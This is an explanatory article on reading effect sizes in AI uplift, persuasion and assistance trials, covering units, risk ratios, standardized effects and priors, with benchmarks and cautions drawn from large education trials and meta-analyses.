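# Realistic effect sizes for trials of AI uplift, persuasion and assistance

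## What do these trials measure, and in what units?

Randomized trials of artificial intelligence (AI) test whether access to an AI system helps people complete tasks they would otherwise fail, changes their opinions, or improves their work or study. AI benchmarks test the model alone, on a fixed set of questions or tasks. A model can score well on a biology benchmark and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Governments and AI companies therefore increasingly use trials with human participants when they judge whether a model is safe to release.

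The most common name for this work is the "human uplift study". Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance, compared with people who lack access. However, organizations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the name a misnomer, because it implies an improvement that some of these trials do not find.

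### Three kinds of trial

Uplift trials in the narrower, safety-related sense compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Persuasion trials compare a conversation in which an AI argues for a position to one in which nobody argues for anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with either a persuader or an AI that kept to a neutral, non-political topic.

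Assistance trials compare students or workers with and without AI on outcomes such as test scores or the time a job takes. Paskov and colleagues list software developers, lawyers, customer service staff and academic researchers among the groups these trials have covered.

### Who is compared with whom

All three designs assign the AI at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference then comes from the AI or from chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. Some studies randomize only in part. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten of the participants alternated in a fixed order between tasks with AI and tasks without. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability,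 but the tasks may differ in difficulty, and people improve with practice.

The control group doesn't get the treatment, and what it has instead determines what the trial measures. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control group had search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to an already useful internet, which is a harder test than comparing AI with nothing. Controls in persuasion trials serve a different purpose. People may answer differently the second time just because they were asked twice, so researchers measure that change in a control group that has a neutral chat, and subtract it.

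Another safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers file their main outcome and planned analysis, with a timestamp, before they collect data. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues preregistered one main outcome, the completion of three core tasks in sequence, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. Other results from the trial were more favorable to AI. On cell culture alone (keeping human cells alive through several transfers), the AI group succeeded more often, 68.8% against 55.3%. A statistical model that the team chose after the fact put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. All of these figures are legitimate, but a reader who knows which one the team had promised to report can give the others less weight.

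### Being offered AI and using it

Some people who get access to an AI system ignore it, and some people in the control group find a way to use one anyway. A trial can therefore estimate two different effects. The effect of the offer compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to the control group, whatever they went on to do. The effect of use concerns the people who take up the AI because they have access, and it is usually larger:

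effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose offering people AI raises their success rate from 20% to 26%, and 60% of the AI group use it while nobody in the control group does. The effect of the offer is 6 percentage points. The effect of use is 10 points (6 / 0.6), assuming the offer changes nothing for those who don't use the AI.

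Researchers sometimes analyse only the participants who followed the protocol. When Hong and colleagues restricted their cell culture results to people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates became 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference, which had narrowly missed statistical significance (the conventional threshold for ruling out chance), became significant. This is the effect among diligent attenders rather than the effect of using AI, since attending a session is not the same as using AI. The restriction also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the people who stay in one group may differ from those who stay in the other.

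Which effect matters depends on the decision. The effect of offering AI is the better guide to what a release will do across a population of users, many of them half-hearted. For a determined attacker, the effect of using AI seems more accurate, though it may still be too low if the attacker is more practised than the participants. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few more years.

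### Ratios, differences and odds

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers commonly state the effect in one of three ways. The success rate is p₁ with AI and p₀ without it.

- Risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀. A ratio of 2 is "twofold uplift". The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.
- Risk difference = p₁ − p₀, in percentage points (pp).
- Odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3.

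For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as test scores, the usual measure is the standardized effect size, often written d:

d = (mean with AI − mean without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 1 SD to about the 84th.

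Putting a success rate on the same footing as a test score takes one more step:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

Converting an odds ratio to a standardized effect size assumes that each pass or fail reflects a continuous level of performance, and that AI shifts everyone's performance by the same amount. If performance follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve, the logarithm of the odds ratio is the size of that shift. Dividing it by the distribution's standard deviation, π ÷ √3 (about 1.81), gives the shift in standard deviations. The table shows all four measures for some invented cases and for the cell culture result.

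| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Approximate SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 pp | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 pp | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 7% | 1.4 | 2 pp | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 58% | 1.16 | 8 pp | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% (cell culture) | 1.25 | 13.5 pp | 1.8 | 0.32 |

A rise from 5% to 25% is large in every unit. A rise from 50% to 58% looks small as a ratio (1.16), but it adds 80 successes per thousand attempts. A rise from 5% to 7% is about the same size in SD and looks much larger as a ratio ("40% more likely to succeed"), but it adds only 20 successes per thousand. The conversion to SD is approximate, but it doesn't depend heavily on the assumed distribution of underlying performance. If that distribution is normal, the rises from 5% to 25% and from 50% to 58% are 0.97 and 0.20 SD.

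Ratios also have a ceiling. If half of the control group completes a task, the ratio of success rates cannot exceed 2. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the control group's success rate. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. A ratio of that size could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, which would have very different implications for risk. It is just as important to know whether a paper reports a ratio of success rates or an odds ratio, because an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 20% success rate only to about 51%.

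The risk ratio also becomes unstable at very low success rates. In the biology trial, the 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the control group were four people and five people. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have turned an apparent loss of 21% into an apparent gain of 18%. For dangerous tasks, where few novices succeed, it seems wise to ask for the raw counts first.

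### Points on an opinion scale

Persuasion researchers also use percentage points, but with a different meaning. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion between the treated and control groups after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of participants moved by 50. It does not mean that AI converted a tenth of them. The conversion rate is a separate measure and can sound much more alarming. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. One problem with this measure is that it counts someone who moves from 49 to 51 but not someone who moves from 5 to 45. In the same team's charity experiment,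 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point was one penny per person.

Comparing an opinion shift with a test score requires the standard deviation (SD) of the opinion scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports SDs of 25.7 points before a conversation with a persuasive chatbot and 27.1 after, among 1,500 UK adults who each rated one of 60 policies. A shift of 10 points is therefore 0.39 SD by the first figure and 0.37 by the second. Only the spread of opinions from this trial is useful here, because all participants, including the control group, talked with the persuasive chatbot. The experiment varied only what they learned about it beforehand.

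The two results are close, but the choice of standard deviation can make a much larger difference. A 5-point gain on an exam is 0.5 SD if the researcher divides by the spread within one selective class, say 10 points, but 0.25 SD if the researcher divides by a national spread of 20. The spread of people's *changes* in score is often narrower than the spread of the scores themselves, so dividing by it also inflates the figure. Noisy measurement widens the spread and so shrinks the effect size.

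### Small, medium and large

Many readers judge standardized effects by labels that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, which call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen wanted to help researchers choose sample sizes when there was little systematic evidence on how large effects usually are. The labels are based on a handful of small, tightly controlled laboratory experiments in social psychology, mostly with undergraduates. Cohen later advised using them only when no better basis was available. In education, hundreds of trials now provide a better basis, and the values drawn from them are much lower.

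The labels can mislead in both directions when applied to AI trials. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that short persuasive texts written by language models in 2022 moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points out of 100 relative to a neutral text. If opinion were spread as it was in the UK trial, that shift would be roughly 0.08 to 0.15 SD. This is less than "small" by Cohen's standard, though a campaign might be very pleased to shift a whole electorate by that much. The rise from 5% to 7% in the table just reaches "small", but few people would call it that if the task were building a weapon. A label for the size of an effect doesn't indicate the stakes or whether the effect is unusual for its kind.

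### Why write down an expectation first

A prior is a probability distribution for the size of an effect, which an evaluator writes down before seeing the trial's data. The evaluator needs it to choose a sensible number of participants and to decide how far to pull a surprising estimate back toward what seemed plausible beforehand. Writing the prior down first helps keep the surprising result from influencing that decision.

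Trial planners often choose the effect size they want to detect without evidence that it is realistic. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* describes a persuasion experiment designed to detect an effect of 0.15 SD, and states in its appendix that there was "no scientific justification for this number".

That 2026 paper used 0.15 because it matched a 25% cut in the chatbot's persuasiveness and looked like the smallest effect that would matter. This is a defensible way to size a study, but it doesn't establish which effects are likely. This limitation is more serious in small trials. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and no adjustment for earlier scores, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is about 0.53 SD or larger.

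## How large are effects in education's best trials?

The smallest effect that a trial with 110 participants can reliably detect is about 0.53 SD. An effect that large would be exceptional in a school, since more than 90% of the effects in the largest collection of randomized education trials are smaller. Education trials are a good guide to ordinary effect sizes because many of them involve thousands of students and a few funders publish every result.

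### What to compare an effect with

Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, argued that there is no universal scale for judging whether an effect is large, because that depends on the programme, the students and the outcome. They suggested comparing an effect with normal yearly growth, existing gaps between groups of students, and the effects of similar programmes, and they calculated all three benchmarks for American schools.

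To measure yearly growth, the team took national test results, subtracted each grade's average score from the next grade's, and divided by the standard deviation. Reading scores rise by 0.97 SD between first and second grade, by 0.32 SD between fifth and sixth, and by only 0.06 SD between eleventh and twelfth. An effect of 0.10 SD is therefore about a tenth of a year's progress for a seven-year-old and more than a year's for a seventeen-year-old. The 0.06 figure is uncertain, because its margin of error is 0.11 SD and some students have dropped out by then. Converting effects into "months of learning" has the same problems. In mathematics, 0.20 SD is less than two months of learning for a second grader and more than seven for a ninth grader.

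Achievement gaps between groups of students are often larger than a year's growth. Black fourth graders scored 0.83 SD below white fourth graders in reading, and children poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches scored 0.74 SD below the rest. An effect of 0.10 SD is about an eighth of the first gap, but a programme that helped everyone equally would not narrow the gap. Hill and colleagues also compared weak schools (at the 10th percentile of their district) with average ones, after adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier scores. In reading, the difference ranged from 0.07 to 0.43 SD across districts and grades.

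The team collected 468 effects from 61 randomized studies of similar programmes. The average effect was 0.33 SD in elementary schools, 0.51 SD in middle schools and 0.27 SD in high schools. These averages are much higher than those in later collections, partly because many of the studies used tests written to fit the programme.

The three comparisons can make the same result look quite different. For a fourth grader's reading, 0.10 SD is a quarter of a year's growth, an eighth of the gap between black and white students, and less than a third of the average effect in those elementary school studies. Growth and gaps help show whether an effect matters, but an evaluator writing down a prior needs the comparison with similar programmes, because only their record shows whether an effect is surprising.

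### The distribution of effects

The typical effect is much lower in later collections. Kraft compiled 1,942 effects from 747 randomized education trials, covering students from preschool through high school. The median effect was 0.10 SD, the 90th percentile was 0.47 SD, and one effect in four was zero or negative. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36% of effects on standardized tests in such trials are below 0.05 SD, and added that publication bias surely hides many more failures.

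A small number of very large results raise the mean of the 1,942 effects to 0.16 SD. Weighting each effect by its sample size cuts the mean to 0.04 SD. Neither mean matches the median, so an evaluator who expects "the average effect" should say which average.

Kraft used this distribution to set new effect-size benchmarks to replace Cohen's labels. An effect below 0.05 SD is small, one from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD is medium, and one of 0.20 SD or more is large. The cut-offs fall at the 37th and 69th percentiles, dividing the effects into rough thirds. They are meant as a starting point. Kraft suggested cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.30 SD for tests of early reading, where effects are larger. An effect of 0.15 or even 0.10 SD would be impressive in a large, preregistered trial with a broad test.

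An effect of 0.20 SD, which Cohen called small, is large relative to what a year of school achieves. By fifth grade, students improve by about 0.40 SD or less over a school year, and schools account for only around 40% of that improvement. The rest comes from growing up and from learning elsewhere. A year of schooling therefore adds about 0.16 SD, takes more than 1,000 hours and costs over $10,000 per student. That makes it a medium-sized intervention by the new cut-offs. A gain of 0.20 SD in achievement is also associated with about 2% higher annual earnings over a lifetime.

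The US Department of Education funded 49 of the 747 trials. It requires researchers to preregister their designs and report their findings, so disappointing results are less likely to be missing. The median of the 139 effects in these trials is 0.03 SD, and the 90th percentile is 0.23 SD, about half the 90th percentile for all 747 trials.

### Large trials in England and the United States

The best evidence on typical effects comes from funders that publish the results of all their trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 trials from two such funders, England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the US National Center for Education Evaluation. The trials involved more than 1.2 million students, with a median of 2,386 per trial. Both funders use independent evaluators, require researchers to preregister their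 analyses, and select programmes that look promising.

The mean effect was 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.08, and the median was 0.03 SD. Individual results ranged from −0.16 to 0.74 SD. About 23% of the trials found a statistically significant benefit, and 3% found significant harm.

Many of these trials could not show whether the programme worked. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so an estimate of zero would typically be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.15 SD. The average minimum detectable effect was 0.21 SD, more than three times the mean effect. Only nine of the 141 trials had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD.

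Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypotheses were that the programme has no effect and that it has a positive effect, probably below 0.4 SD. A factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if the programme works. The researchers called a trial uninformative if the factor was between 1/3 and 3, because neither hypothesis then predicted the data much better than the other. By this standard, 40% of the trials were uninformative, 38% favoured no effect and 23% favoured a benefit.

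This is a poor return on EEF trials, which cost around £500,000 each. Nevill's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* put the foundation's total commitment at more than £110 million for evaluations of 190 programmes. Larger samples would improve precision only slowly. Even in the simplest design, which assigns students individually, detecting an effect of 0.04 SD takes nearly 20,000 participants.

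The average across the 141 trials is still precise, with an interval only 0.04 SD wide, because chance errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. Together, the trials are a good guide to what large trials of promising programmes usually find, even though each one is only weak evidence on whether its own programme works.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer three possible explanations for the small effects and don't choose between them. The research behind the programmes may be unreliable. The research may be sound, but developers or schools turned it into poor programmes. Or the programmes may work in ways that the trials are poorly suited to detecting. In one EEF trial, for example, researchers offered pupils financial incentives to raise their motivation, but the main outcome was their scores in a national exam. Knowing which explanation is right matters more for improving schools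 than for predicting the next trial's result, since all three imply small effects on broad, distant outcomes.

Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, extended the record to 119 EEF trials published up to 2025 and found that confidence intervals had not narrowed appreciably. They calculate that the typical interval, 0.24 SD wide, is 2.4 times the size of the typical effect. A trial with a median estimate is statistically indistinguishable from trials with estimates anywhere from the 10th to the 70th percentile, so ranking programmes by their estimates is close to meaningless. They recommend using trials mainly to test theories, with outcomes close to what the programme targets, which are easier to shift. Such trials would be more informative, but they would also produce larger effects that are not comparable with the ones above.

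### Low- and middle-income countries

*How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) collected 234 studies from 51 low- and middle-income countries, including 138 randomized trials. The median effect on reading and mathematics was again 0.10 SD, and the 90th percentile was 0.45 SD. The median effect on access to school (enrolment, attendance and dropout) was a little smaller, at 0.07 SD.

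| Collection of randomized trials | Trials | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries, standardized tests | 747 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Part of the above: funded by the US Department of Education | 49 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Two funders that publish every result (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis) | 141 | not given | 0.03 | 0.06 | not given |
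| Low- and middle-income countries, learning (Evans and Yuan) | 96 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Low- and middle-income countries, access (Evans and Yuan) | 73 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

*All effects are in SD.*

The agreement between rich and poor countries is surprising, given how different their schools are. It may be partly due to shared research and publication habits. The two collections that include trials from all kinds of funders have a median of 0.10 SD, whereas the trials under strict reporting rules have a median of 0.03 SD.

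Some programmes have large effects. One in Uganda, which trained teachers to teach reading in the children's mother tongue and gave them materials, raised reading scores by 0.64 SD. Evans and Yuan also point out that a modest average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average of 0.23 SD could mean that three quarters of the students gained nothing and the rest gained 0.92 SD. In trials of dangerous capabilities, a large gain for a few participants could matter more than the average.

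### Cost and the chance of scaling up

An effect size doesn't measure what a programme costs, so Kraft's scheme combines the three sizes of effect with three levels of cost per pupil: low (under $500), moderate ($500 to just under $4,000) and high ($4,000 or more). The cost levels are rougher than the effect-size cut-offs because they come from only 68 programmes. In the resulting nine-cell grid, a medium effect at low cost can be better value than a large effect at moderate cost.

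The final step is to judge, without numerical cut-offs, whether the programme would be easy, reasonable or hard to extend. The evaluator asks whether the effect would be similar in a large and diverse population, whether other people would deliver the programme properly, and whether it is politically feasible. Four programmes show how the judgements combine.

| Programme | Effect on mathematics | Cost per pupil | Cell in the grid | Prospects for extending it |
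|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free breakfast for all pupils | 0.09 SD | $50 to $200 a year | Medium effect, low cost | Easy: needs little skill or training |
| Individual tutoring during the school day | 0.23 SD | More than $2,500 a year | Large effect, moderate cost | Reasonable: schools must find and train good tutors |
| Teacher bonuses, repaid if pupils don't improve | 0.22 SD | $40 to $200 | Large effect, low cost | Doubtful: unions would probably object |
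| Investment in school buildings | 0.08 SD after six years | About $5,000 over six years | Medium effect, high cost | Good: requires few changes in behaviour |

The tutoring effect is more than twice the breakfast effect, but breakfast produces at least about five times as much improvement per dollar. The comparison also favors tutoring, because 0.23 SD is the effect of receiving tutoring, while the breakfast figure is the effect of offering breakfast to everyone. Offering tutoring had an effect of 0.13 SD.

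AI systems would rate well on this grid because many of them cost little per user, and a company can extend access to millions of people without training any staff. A small effect from a chatbot could therefore matter more than the same effect from a tutoring programme, whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

### Objections to effect-size benchmarks

Adrian Simpson, a professor of mathematics education at Durham University and the most persistent critic of these tables, argues that effect size measures the clarity of a study rather than the effectiveness of a programme. Researchers choose the participants, the test and the control group, and these choices affect both the difference between the groups and the standard deviation it is divided by. For example, if a programme improves only the addition of fractions, its effect could be large on a test of adding fractions, medium on a test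 of all arithmetic with fractions, and small on a general mathematics test, though the children have learned the same thing. Similarly, the tutoring effect is 0.23 SD when the difference is divided by the standard deviation in the control group, but 0.19 SD when it is divided by the larger standard deviation among students nationally.

In 2023, Educational Researcher published a note by Simpson on the new cut-offs, followed by Kraft's article on how often programmes fail. One of Simpson's two technical complaints is that the sign of an effect is often arbitrary, because many trials compare two programmes and either could count as the treatment. The collection includes one comparison of mathematics textbooks twice, as 0.17 SD and as −0.17 SD. If the cut-offs had come only from the federally funded trials, they would have been −0.05 and 0.05 SD, and an effect of exactly zero would have counted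 as medium.

The other complaint is that the collection includes results that give no good evidence of an effect. A study of daily report cards for children with attention disorders found 0.08 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.60. The study reported no benefit, yet the new scale labels the result a medium effect. When Simpson kept only the statistically significant results and ignored their signs, the cut-offs rose to 0.18 and 0.36 SD.

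Kraft responded that such debates obscure the main lesson of the data, which is that attempts to improve education often fail, and that any method of judging effects should start from how common failure is. This seems right for setting expectations. Someone planning a trial doesn't know whether the programme will work, so the distribution should include failures. Keeping only significant results also inflates the cut-offs automatically. In a trial with a confidence interval 0.30 SD wide, an estimate has to exceed about 0.15 SD to be significant, so the filter discards small effects even when they are real. The complaint about signs is fair for comparisons of two rival programmes. It is weaker when one group gets something extra and the other carries on as usual, though Simpson says few trials in the collection are like that.

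Simpson also challenged the finding that 40% of large trials are uninformative. The Bayes factors depend on what range of effects the researcher considers plausible, and Simpson argued that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis should have used the trial designers' beliefs, or at least allowed for a wider range. Their reply, *The value of consensus priors*, defends the original choice and reports that other choices do not substantially change the conclusions. Simpson's objection does not affect the width of the confidence intervals, which does not depend on a prior.

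The broader argument about study design is harder to rebut, and recent evidence supports it. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, examined 197 studies of reading and language in low- and middle-income countries. Evans also helped to compile the distribution for those countries. They found that reading one more word per minute could equal a gain of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations, an 18-fold difference. Converting the raw gains to standard deviations also changed which programmes appeared to work best.

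Much of the variation in effect sizes comes from the denominator, the standard deviation. If most children in the control group cannot read at all, their scores bunch together at zero and the standard deviation is small, so each extra word read raises the effect size by more. The same could happen in AI trials that give novices very difficult tasks. If nearly everyone without AI scores zero, a slight improvement can produce a very large effect size.

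Kraft handles differences in design by comparing a result only with broadly similar studies and adjusting expectations for features such as the type of test. Simpson answers that this works only if the studies' designs are effectively identical. Both positions are reasonable, but for different uses of the numbers. An 18-fold difference in the value of a word makes the numbers nearly useless for deciding which of two programmes is better. Design is less of a problem when predicting what a new trial will report, because it will affect the new trial too. The prediction then depends on choosing past trials with similar participants, outcomes and control groups.

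Rossiter and colleagues ask researchers to report the raw effect alongside the standardized one, and to show the distribution of scores used to calculate the standard deviation. Only 23% of the papers they examined reported both effects.

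## Why did education's early studies report larger effects?

Education researchers once expected effects much larger than 0.10 SD. In 1993, Lipsey and Wilson reviewed more than 300 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and found a mean effect of 0.50 SD. The most famous figure from that period came from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who claimed in 1984 that individual tutoring raises achievement by 2 SD, or "2 sigma". That would move a median student to the 98th percentile.

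### Bloom's two standard deviations

Bloom's evidence came mainly from the doctoral dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke at the University of Chicago. Paul von Hippel reread both for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and found that the experiments were small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to a conventional class, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which a whole class also gets feedback and retests. The younger children studied probability and the older ones cartography. After three weeks, the tutored children scored about 2 SD higher than the conventional class on a test of that material.

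Tutoring produced only about half of this 2 SD difference. Tutored children who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's experiment) received corrections and took another quiz, while the conventional class did neither. In Anania's experiment, these tutored children's scores rose by 11 percentage points on the retest in the first week and by 30 in the third. The mastery-learning group, which had retests but no tutors, beat the conventional class by 1.1 SD. That leaves 0.9 SD for the tutoring, some of which may be due to the tutors' special training.

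The choice of test probably explains much of the rest. Anania and Burke deliberately picked topics the children had never studied, and large gains are easier to produce when everyone starts from zero. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik reviewed 65 studies of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests the researchers had written, but only 0.27 SD on standardized tests. If the same ratio applied to the remaining 0.9 SD, the effect on a standardized test would have been about 0.29 SD.

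This rough calculation gives an answer close to what later trials found. Saga Education, a tutoring provider in Chicago, gave pairs of students a trained tutor for 45 minutes a day, and their mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. Kraft estimates that Bloom's effects are 8 to 20 times as large as those in several recent trials of daily tutoring, even though the recent programmes lasted a school year.

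Readers had reasons to doubt the larger effects at the time. Bloom took several of the figures in his essay from a summary by Herbert Walberg, and relabelled Walberg's 0.40 SD for tutoring as the effect of remedial tutoring by other students. In 1987, the education researcher Robert Slavin challenged the evidence for mastery learning. *Things I Have Learned about Meta-Analysis Since 1990* (Bernard, 2014) compares Slavin's review with two others from the same decade. One found an average effect of 0.94 SD and the other a median between 0.40 and 0.60 SD. Slavin applied stricter rules about which studies to include, kept only four for this estimate, and found a median of zero.

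### False effects and narrow ones

Nobody has replicated the 2 sigma result, but it was probably not a fluke. Another team that used the same lessons, retests and final test might well find a very large effect again. It was a mistake to expect tutoring alone to produce an effect that large regardless of the test.

Other large effects are overestimates, either because chance pushed the estimate up or because the researchers reported only their best result. Repeating the same trial would produce a smaller effect on the same test.

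Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should distinguish a real gain on one task from an estimate inflated by chance or selective reporting. If AI helps novices keep human cells alive, the gain may matter even if they are no better at the rest of biology, because an attacker might need that skill. An inflated estimate overstates the danger even for that task.

### Tests that match the treatment

The main measurements of inflation come from Cheung and Slavin (2016), who compared 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Kraft cites several reviews that found effects 2 to 4 times as large on researchers' own tests and specialized tests matched to the treatment.

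The simplest reason is that the test covers material that only the treated group studied. Slavin and Nancy Madden compared such tests with tests of material that both groups had studied, and the first kind gave much larger effects in every comparison. Their study appears in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). The encyclopedia excludes the first kind of test from its own reviews of programmes.

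Researchers can also favour a programme less obviously, by writing questions that resemble its exercises or use its vocabulary. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) looked for signs of this in students' answers to individual questions, using 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on the researchers' own tests, where effects also varied more from question to question. In one vocabulary test, the effect was about 0.5 SD overall but more than 3 SD on the word "settle", although the programme reportedly did not teach that word directly.

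This variation explained only about 15% of the gap between the two types of test. Other differences between the trials could account for part of the gap, because only a handful of trials used both types. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin had more data, 373 studies with 1,553 effects according to EdCentral. They found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 SD even between tests in the same study, according to Gilbert and Soland.

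A large effect on the researchers' own test doesn't prove that students were coached for it, because independent tests can miss much of what a programme teaches and so understate a real gain. Effects also usually get smaller with each step between what a programme changes directly and the outcome being measured. For example, coaching teachers improves their teaching by 0.47 SD but their students' achievement by only 0.18 SD, because the students benefit only if the better teaching leads them to learn more.

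### Small samples

In Cheung and Slavin's data, small trials also had effects about twice as large as those in large trials. The difference was larger in the 747 trials that Kraft compiled, where the median effect was 0.24 SD in trials with up to 100 students and 0.03 SD in those with more than 2,000. The three size groups in between had medians of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09 SD, so the decline was uneven. Evans and Yuan also found larger and more variable effects in small studies in low- and middle-income countries.

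Small samples make estimates noisier. Noise alone doesn't raise the average estimate, but it raises the average published estimate when researchers are more likely to publish significant results. With two equal groups and no adjustment for earlier scores, an estimate must reach about 0.39 SD to be statistically significant in a trial of 100 students, but only about 0.09 SD in a trial of 2,000. A small trial with a significant positive result will therefore report a large effect, even if the true effect is small.

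The spread of results suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the larger effects in small trials. If small trials tested programmes no better than those in large trials, and researchers published every result, very bad results would be about as common as very good ones. But in trials with up to 100 students, the 90th percentile is 0.77 SD and the 10th percentile is only −0.10 SD. Either many bad results are missing or the programmes in small trials really have larger effects.

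Small trials probably report larger effects partly because researchers can supervise them closely, and partly because an expensive programme may be affordable only for a few students. Neitzel, Pellegrini and colleagues found that effects declined with sample size even after accounting for study design and the types of programme and test. They considered publication bias, more intensive programmes, differences in rigour, and unusually good delivery that nobody could sustain on a larger scale, but even together these did not fully explain the decline.

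### Results that never appear

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals favour successful results. In Cheung and Slavin's collection, effects were about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents. Polanin and colleagues found that published effects were larger by 0.18 SD across 81 meta-analyses covering more than 6,000 studies, according to the Texas Center for Learning Disabilities' *Differences Between Published and Unpublished Effect Sizes* (2017).

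When published effects are twice as large as unpublished ones, the right correction to the published average depends on the share of studies that went unpublished. If half of all studies are published, with an average effect of 0.30 SD, and the other half average 0.15 SD, the overall average is 0.225 SD, so the published average should be cut by a quarter. The cut would approach a half only if nearly all studies were unpublished.

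Reviewers can usually count unpublished studies only if somebody wrote them up. To find the others as well, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, searched trial registries, grant databases and other records for trials of text messages, calls and apps that involve parents in their children's education. They found 82 trials, 24 of which had no written report. They estimated that researchers write up 87% of significant results on test scores and 75% of insignificant ones. For school enrolment, the estimates are 99% and 60%, but they are based on few studies.

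After correction, the average effect on test scores was 0.05 SD. The bias for this outcome seems fairly mild, perhaps because the trials are recent and many researchers registered them in advance. Bergman and Chowanajin also found smaller underlying effects in larger trials, even in a model that allowed for missing reports, possibly because researchers who expect a small effect recruit more participants.

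### Who runs the trial

Developers who test their own programmes tend to find larger effects. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same programmes and found effects 1.7 times as large when the developer had conducted or paid for the study, after adjusting for other features of the studies and programmes. An earlier draft, described in The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* (2019), covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, so the comparison within programmes depends on a small group.

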